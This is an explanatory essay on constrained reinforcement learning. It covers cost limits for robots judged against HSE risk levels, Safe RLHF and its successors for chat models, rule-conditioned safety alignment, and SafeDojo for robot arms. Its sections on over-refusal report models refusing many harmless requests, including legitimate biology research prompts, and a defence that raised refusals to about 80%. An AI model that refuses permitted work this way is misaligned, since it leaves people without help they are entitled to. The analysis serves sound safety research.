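Some small risks of an unacceptable outcome may be acceptable, even when that outcome is death. HSE's limits on the risk of death are above zero. HSE points out that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more lives, for example by powering life-support machines.

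When each unit of cost is a catastrophe, though, the two positions are close in practice. If a unit of cost is a death, so that p = 1, and a person is exposed to 10,000 episodes a year, the public maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a limit of one death in 100 million episodes. In training, this limit is indistinguishable from zero, and confirming it directly would take about 300 million episodes without a death. Under either position, a limit of 25 collisions with people per episode is far too high.

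#### What zero costs

Among the routes, only A meets a cost limit of zero, and its return is 2, compared with 12 for C. If every useful action in a task carries some risk, a robot may have to do nothing to meet that limit.

Current algorithms also have difficulty reaching zero cost. With a limit of zero, a Lagrangian method's multiplier can never fall, and many of CPO's updates are recovery steps. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest predicted cost reduction within the trust region. This share is 75% in the main experiments, so if the largest predicted reduction is 4, the update must have a predicted reduction of at least 3. Within that requirement, the update can also raise the return. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of SB-TRPO converges to the lowest attainable cost and the highest return at that cost.

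The experiments used a cost limit of zero for every algorithm. On the four tasks that involved pushing an object or reaching goals, no algorithm avoided violations in more than 93% of episodes, and the safest one on each task had a negative return. SB-TRPO had positive returns but avoided violations in only 66% to 79% of episodes. Its average cost on the two goal-reaching tasks was 18, which is closer to the usual limit of 25 than to zero. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

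Zero is therefore a sensible target for training when the harm is severe, but it can't be the test for deployment, because no finite number of episodes without a violation can prove that the violation rate is zero. Somebody still has to decide what violation rate the tests must rule out.

### Training to a stricter limit

The limit that a policy must meet should depend on the harm, but the limit used in training can be a different number. The training limit is a setting of the algorithm, and a designer can lower it to allow for noisy measurements, training that misses its target, or real conditions worse than the simulator's. Keeping the two limits separate answers part of the objection that positive limits confuse the problem with the algorithm's settings.

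For example, if real costs could be up to twice the simulated ones, meeting a required limit of 25 means training with a limit of 12.5. On the routes, this lowers the best simulated return from 12.5 to 8.25. A margin reduces return much less where the frontier is flatter, as it is between costs of 20 and 25.

A stricter training limit doesn't always produce a safer policy. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports an example from Safety Gym, where the aim was to eliminate violations. With a limit of 0.5, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached a cost of about 0.5, but with a limit of zero, neither reached zero. The paper also tested negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO had almost no violations at −0.1 and none at −1.0, but its return dropped significantly. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

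The difference comes from how the algorithms respond to an impossible limit. He and colleagues explain that CPO then makes the most cautious updates it can, considering only the constraint and not the reward. In PPO-Lagrangian, a negative limit changes the penalty only slightly. If the cost is 5, lowering the limit from 0 to −0.1 makes the multiplier rise by 5.1 times its step size instead of 5 times. With a negative limit, the multiplier would in principle keep rising even at zero cost, so a much longer run might give a different result.

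He and colleagues had more success changing the cost signal. They first added a cost for every step towards the nearest hazard, so moving from 1 metre away to 0.8 metres added 0.2. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return, but CPO's return fell. They then searched automatically for an additional cost function, starting with 50 random candidates. At each stage, they trained both algorithms with every candidate, kept the best 10% and altered those at random to produce the next set. With the resulting function, they report zero violations and returns comparable to those of the original algorithms. Penalising the agent before it reaches a hazard therefore appears to work better than setting a negative cost limit.

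A margin also can't correct a cost function that measures harm inaccurately. On Goal, Li and colleagues lowered the training limit for the method without a dead zone from 20 to as low as 10. The method's true cost fell, but its trade-off between return and cost was still worse than PbCRL's. They also point out that a designer who learns the constraint from labels may not know the true limit, and so can't tell how large the margin should be.

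### Who should choose?

Raising the limit from 20 to 50 on the routes gives the robot's operator 3 more units of return and adds 30 units of expected cost. If that cost is danger to other people on the floor, the operator shouldn't choose the limit alone, because it would be gaining return by endangering them. HSE's maximum risk for the public is a tenth of its maximum for workers, and applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good of society. In separate guidance, HSE tells employers to include risks to other companies' workers and the local community.

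The average risk can be low even when some people face a higher one. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in Britain, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords put their tenants at greater risk by not paying for simple safety checks. A robot's operator should likewise report the risk to the most exposed person as well as the average per episode.

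HSE's procedure for setting limits on workplace chemicals is a useful model. One committee assesses the scientific evidence. For substances with no clearly safe level, a second committee weighs the risk to health against the cost of reducing exposure. Both committees include employers, employees and scientific experts, and the public can comment before the limit takes effect. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* also recommends involving the public alongside the technical analysis.

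For a robot, engineers could estimate N, p and the frontier, and a group that includes the people at risk could choose the limit. The group should agree on a maximum before it sees the frontier, so that a large gain in return doesn't influence how much harm it accepts. It can then use the frontier to decide how far below the maximum to set the limit. Few people can judge whether an expected cost of 10 per episode is acceptable, so the engineers should present each option as an annual risk of death or injury and explain how they calculated it.

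## How is the balance set when training language models?

A chat model, a language model trained to answer requests, has to balance reward against harm, as the robot does. A complete answer to a question about making a weapon helps the person asking more than a refusal would, but it puts other people in more danger. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say their paper, *Safe RLHF*, was the first to treat this as a constrained reinforcement learning problem. The state is the user's request, or prompt, and the action is the model's whole response, which ends the episode. No simulator can count the unsafe steps in a piece of text, so both the reward and the cost come from people's judgements.

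### Learning reward and cost from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues collect separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then rank two responses to the same prompt on each quality. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

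The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If response 1 is the more harmful of a pair, training minimises

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two costs in the right order. The other terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without the labels, zero would have no meaning, because adding 10 to the cost of every response to a prompt changes none of the comparisons.

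The terms can also work against each other. Suppose both responses are harmless and both have a cost of −1. The first term pushes C₁ up with a strength of 0.5, while the label pushes it down with a strength of 0.27, so the cost of a harmless response moves towards the unsafe side. On test data, the cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, but about 85% in the next two rounds.

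### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues would ideally keep the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to enforce, so they limit the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt and y a response. (They write the limit as −d.) A further penalty discourages responses that the starting model would have been unlikely to give. The multiplier follows a variant of the gradient rule:

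ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d)

With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes small multipliers slow to grow. At λ = 0.1, the same excess raises λ by only 0.0005, about a hundredth as much. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore exceed the limit for a while before the penalty grows again.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gives both harmful and harmless answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and human labels, trained new reward and cost models, then trained the language model with PPO. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the ones that worked. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

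Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared responses in pairs, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The final model is therefore both more helpful and less harmful than the original on these measures, probably because Alpaca-7B started well below the frontier. The test prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and red-teaming, so the results are only indirect evidence that the model is more helpful on everyday requests.

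Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to Safe RLHF but still did worse, with GPT-4 as the judge. These results don't prove that the multiplier has to adapt during training. In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* should lead to the same model, because the penalty for departing from the starting model breaks ties of the kind that routes A and C produce. A weight between 2 and 5, for example, might have matched Safe RLHF.

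### What does a limit of −3 mean?

A limit of −3 on a learned cost has no plain meaning, unlike a limit of 25 unsafe steps. Because learned costs can be negative, harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose harmless responses have a cost of −5 and severely harmful ones a cost of 20. A model can then meet a limit of 0 with 20% of its responses severely harmful, and a limit of −3 with 8%. The average also hides rare disasters on a robot, but a safe episode there can't have a cost below zero.

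Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If its average cost is 2 on dangerous prompts and −10 on cooking questions, an equal mix averages −4 and meets the limit of −3. Adding cooking questions would make the model look safer without changing its answers to the dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues changed both the prompts and the cost model between rounds, so the limit of −3 they used in two rounds wasn't the same standard in each.

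Several successors to Safe RLHF replace its limit on the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* argues that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and adds a Seldonian test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

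Other successors are designed to simplify training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF requires training three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. SafeDPO (2025) uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, which, like P3O's, has to be large enough to enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text.

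The original scoring models are still in use. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the first-round cost model both to train its language model and to evaluate it, so neither step detects harm that the cost model misses. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses Safe RLHF's objective and a later pair of its scoring models to test a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters. Results like these show how well an algorithm optimises the learned scores, but they are much weaker evidence about harm to people.

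### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid adjusting λ during training. They require the model's average safety score g (the cost with its sign reversed) to exceed the starting model's by at least b. Comparing the two averages cancels out any constant that the scoring model adds to all responses to a prompt. However, if the starting model is dangerous, the trained model may still be dangerous even after a large improvement.

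For any λ, the best model has a known form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) + λg(x, y)) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The dual function, which gives the best score at each λ, therefore depends only on responses from the starting model:

D(λ) = β E_x ln E_y exp((R(x, y) + λ(g(x, y) − ḡ − b)) / β)

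Here ḡ is the starting model's average safety score, and y is drawn from that model. D is convex, so a simple search finds the λ* that minimizes it without training any language model.

For example, suppose the starting model gives a full answer half the time and a careful answer the other half. The full answer has a reward of 2 and a safety score of −1, while the careful one scores 1 on both, so the starting model's average safety score is 0. With b = 0.5, the new model has to give the careful answer 75% of the time. This happens at λ = 1.05 if β = 1, and at λ = 0.555 if β = 0.1. An error in λ matters much more at the smaller β, where a λ of 0.45 would cut the share of careful answers to 27%.

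The main version of the method, MoCAN, has three steps:

1. Collect responses from the starting model and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. Find λ* from these scores.
3. Train the language model once, with R + λ*g as the reward.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. At eight safety margins, the trained models' safety gains were close to the predicted ones. Because the same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, this mainly confirms the calculation. In a more independent comparison, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested at any given level of helpfulness. A second version, PECAN, doesn't use scoring models. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, and infers the scores from how much more likely each makes a response than the original model does. PECAN did slightly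 worse because these probabilities weren't accurate enough.

The estimate of λ* settled after about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. A strict margin relies on very safe responses, which the starting model may rarely give, so a small sample can easily miss them.

LARA, a later method presented in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keeps the language model's parameters frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

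### Safety rules that arrive with the request

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model written safety rules, rather than the number that a limit-conditioned robot policy takes. A game developer's rules might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The operator puts the rules in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's request, and can change them without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues want only authorised users to write rules, and the model's provider to review them, because otherwise anyone who controlled the rules could permit whatever they liked.

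Their training method, CoSAlign, pairs prompts with rules that allow different subsets of eight kinds of risk. It then penalises each response with three error scores:

- a small one for each allowed risk it contains
- a medium one for not addressing the request
- a large one for each disallowed risk

Each response gets an error score, with a penalty of 0.1 for each allowed risk, 1 for a refusal and 3 for each disallowed risk. A response with two allowed risks scores 0.2, so it ranks above a refusal, which ranks above a response that breaks the rules. The model learns to prefer responses with low error from 122,000 pairs of responses.

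Zhang and colleagues evaluate a model by rating each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then multiplying the rating by +1 if the response follows the rules and −1 if it breaks them. The average is the CoSA-Score. A model that refuses everything scores 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, first with rules of a kind seen in training and then with rules about three kinds of risk that training left out.

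| Method | Score, seen rules | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score, unseen rules | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Rules and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign and a self-check | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

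Compared with only putting the rules in the prompt, CoSAlign more than doubled both the share of helpful, safe responses and the share of unsafe ones. It still scored higher because the score is a weighted sum in which one unsafe response cancels one equally helpful safe response. On a test of 200 prompts written by specialists and judged by people, CoSAlign scored 0.597, with 8% of responses helpful but unsafe. Another system scored 0.580 with no such responses, because human annotators had filtered its output. Based on the shares of each kind of response, the second system would rank higher if unsafe responses counted about 1.6 times as heavily, or if no more than 5% of responses were allowed to be unsafe.

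*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores responses against whatever rules it is given. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.6% on the specialists' test and 75.8% on the DynaBench benchmark. The lower score suggests that following unfamiliar rules remains difficult. Both scores measure the reward model's judgements, so they aren't comparable with CoSA-Scores. The paper also reports that training language models with this reward model gives a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than existing methods do.

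### The model that refuses everything

Like the self-driving car that never moves, a chat model that refuses every request would look excellent if it were judged only by a harm score. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) counts refusals in the lowest category of its harm scale, and it attributes the Claude models' low harm scores partly to their refusing more often than the other models in the study.

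A safety method can make a model refuse many safe prompts. In tests on Llama-2 in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a defence called SafeDecoding reduced the success rate of attacks to between 0.05 and 0.22 across the models and datasets tested. But it raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, from 17.83% to about 80%. With SafeInfer, the method proposed in the same work, the refusal rate was 20.09%.

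Developers can instead design the reward so that refusing scores poorly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one gets little. If a user asks for something dangerous, the model gets the most reward by offering a safe alternative or general information. The scheme still trades safety for helpfulness in borderline cases. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful.

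### Comparing two models

Researchers usually measure two rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on both rates and found almost no correlation between them (−0.032). Llama-3-8B, for example, complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones.

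The trade-off can exist even without a correlation across models, because models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a better model can make fewer errors on both. Making a given model more cautious may still lead it to refuse more requests of both kinds. The audit does show that a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety.

When neither model is better on both safety and helpfulness, the choice depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose model P refuses 2% of harmless requests and fulfils 8% of harmful ones, while model Q refuses 11% and fulfils 0.3%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million requests Q fulfils 77 fewer harmful requests than P and refuses about 90,000 more harmless ones. Q is the better choice only if preventing one harmful response is worth almost 1,200 unnecessary refusals. That could be true for instructions for a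 biological weapon, but hardly for a rude joke. The harmful compliance rate doesn't reflect this difference, because both responses count equally towards it.

Some papers avoid this judgement by combining the rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calculates an F1 score in which refusing a harmful request is a correct detection and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, the same as one that refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. With twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones, refusing everything would score 0.8.

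*C-ΔΘ* (2026) sets a limit instead. It calls a method feasible for deployment only if the model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests, then compares the feasible methods by how many harmful requests the model refuses. This reverses the usual constrained problem, because safety is the objective and usefulness is the constraint. The limit rules out a model that refuses everything, but a developer would need a second limit to cap harm.

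#### Which requests, and what counts as a refusal?

Over-refusal rates vary greatly with the choice of harmless requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that Beam is less willing to answer harmless requests on safety-related topics. But on 100,000 prompts sampled from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Beam refused 2.3%, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the correct rate may not be zero. Developers need to test both everyday prompts and harmless requests on safety-related topics, because a model that rarely refuses the former may still refuse legitimate questions from a nurse or a security researcher.

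*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on identical biology research prompts and found refusal rates ranging from 0.6% for three models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate research. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of these benign requests but only 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusals didn't consistently rise with risk. The overall rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Across all the models, 30.2% of responses were direct or indirect refusals, but the rate rises to 47.3% when the 15.8% that complied only partially and the few trials without a response are included.

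### A contact budget for robot arms

Language models can also control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model to finish tasks without touching obstacles, and does the training inside a learned video simulator:

1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of movements.
2. The simulator predicts what the camera would see during each one.
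3. One classifier scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of contact at each step.
4. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
5. The gradient rule adjusts the multiplier, with a limit of 0.2 on the average cost.

Averaging only the highest probabilities prevents a long safe stretch from offsetting a collision, but the limit is still loose. A sequence with three steps where contact is certain and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit.

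The table shows results on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Safe success means finishing the task without any collision. The algorithms trained only on level I, where obstacles are near the target object. On level II, the obstacles are farther away but in the robot's path.

| Method | Success, level I | Safe success, level I | Success, level II | Safe success, level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
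| Starting model (OpenVLA-OFT) | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| WMPO, simulator without a cost limit | 60.62% | 44.88% | 55.75% | 46.12% |
| SafeVLA, cost limit without a simulator | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

SafeDojo leads SafeVLA on level I because it finishes more tasks. With both methods, about 17% of successful episodes involved a collision. The two are practically equal on level II. On a real robot arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% of attempts were completed without a collision. These were the best averages of the methods tested, but they come from a modest number of trials.

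The starting value of the multiplier had a large effect. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update when the cost stays 0.1 below the budget. At that rate, a multiplier that starts at 0.6 would fall only to 0.5 after 20 updates, so the designer is still largely choosing a fixed penalty weight.

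The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't show that the robot meets the original cost constraint in use, because the cost is predicted inside the simulator. The labels also record only whether contact occurs, so a light touch counts the same as a hard impact.
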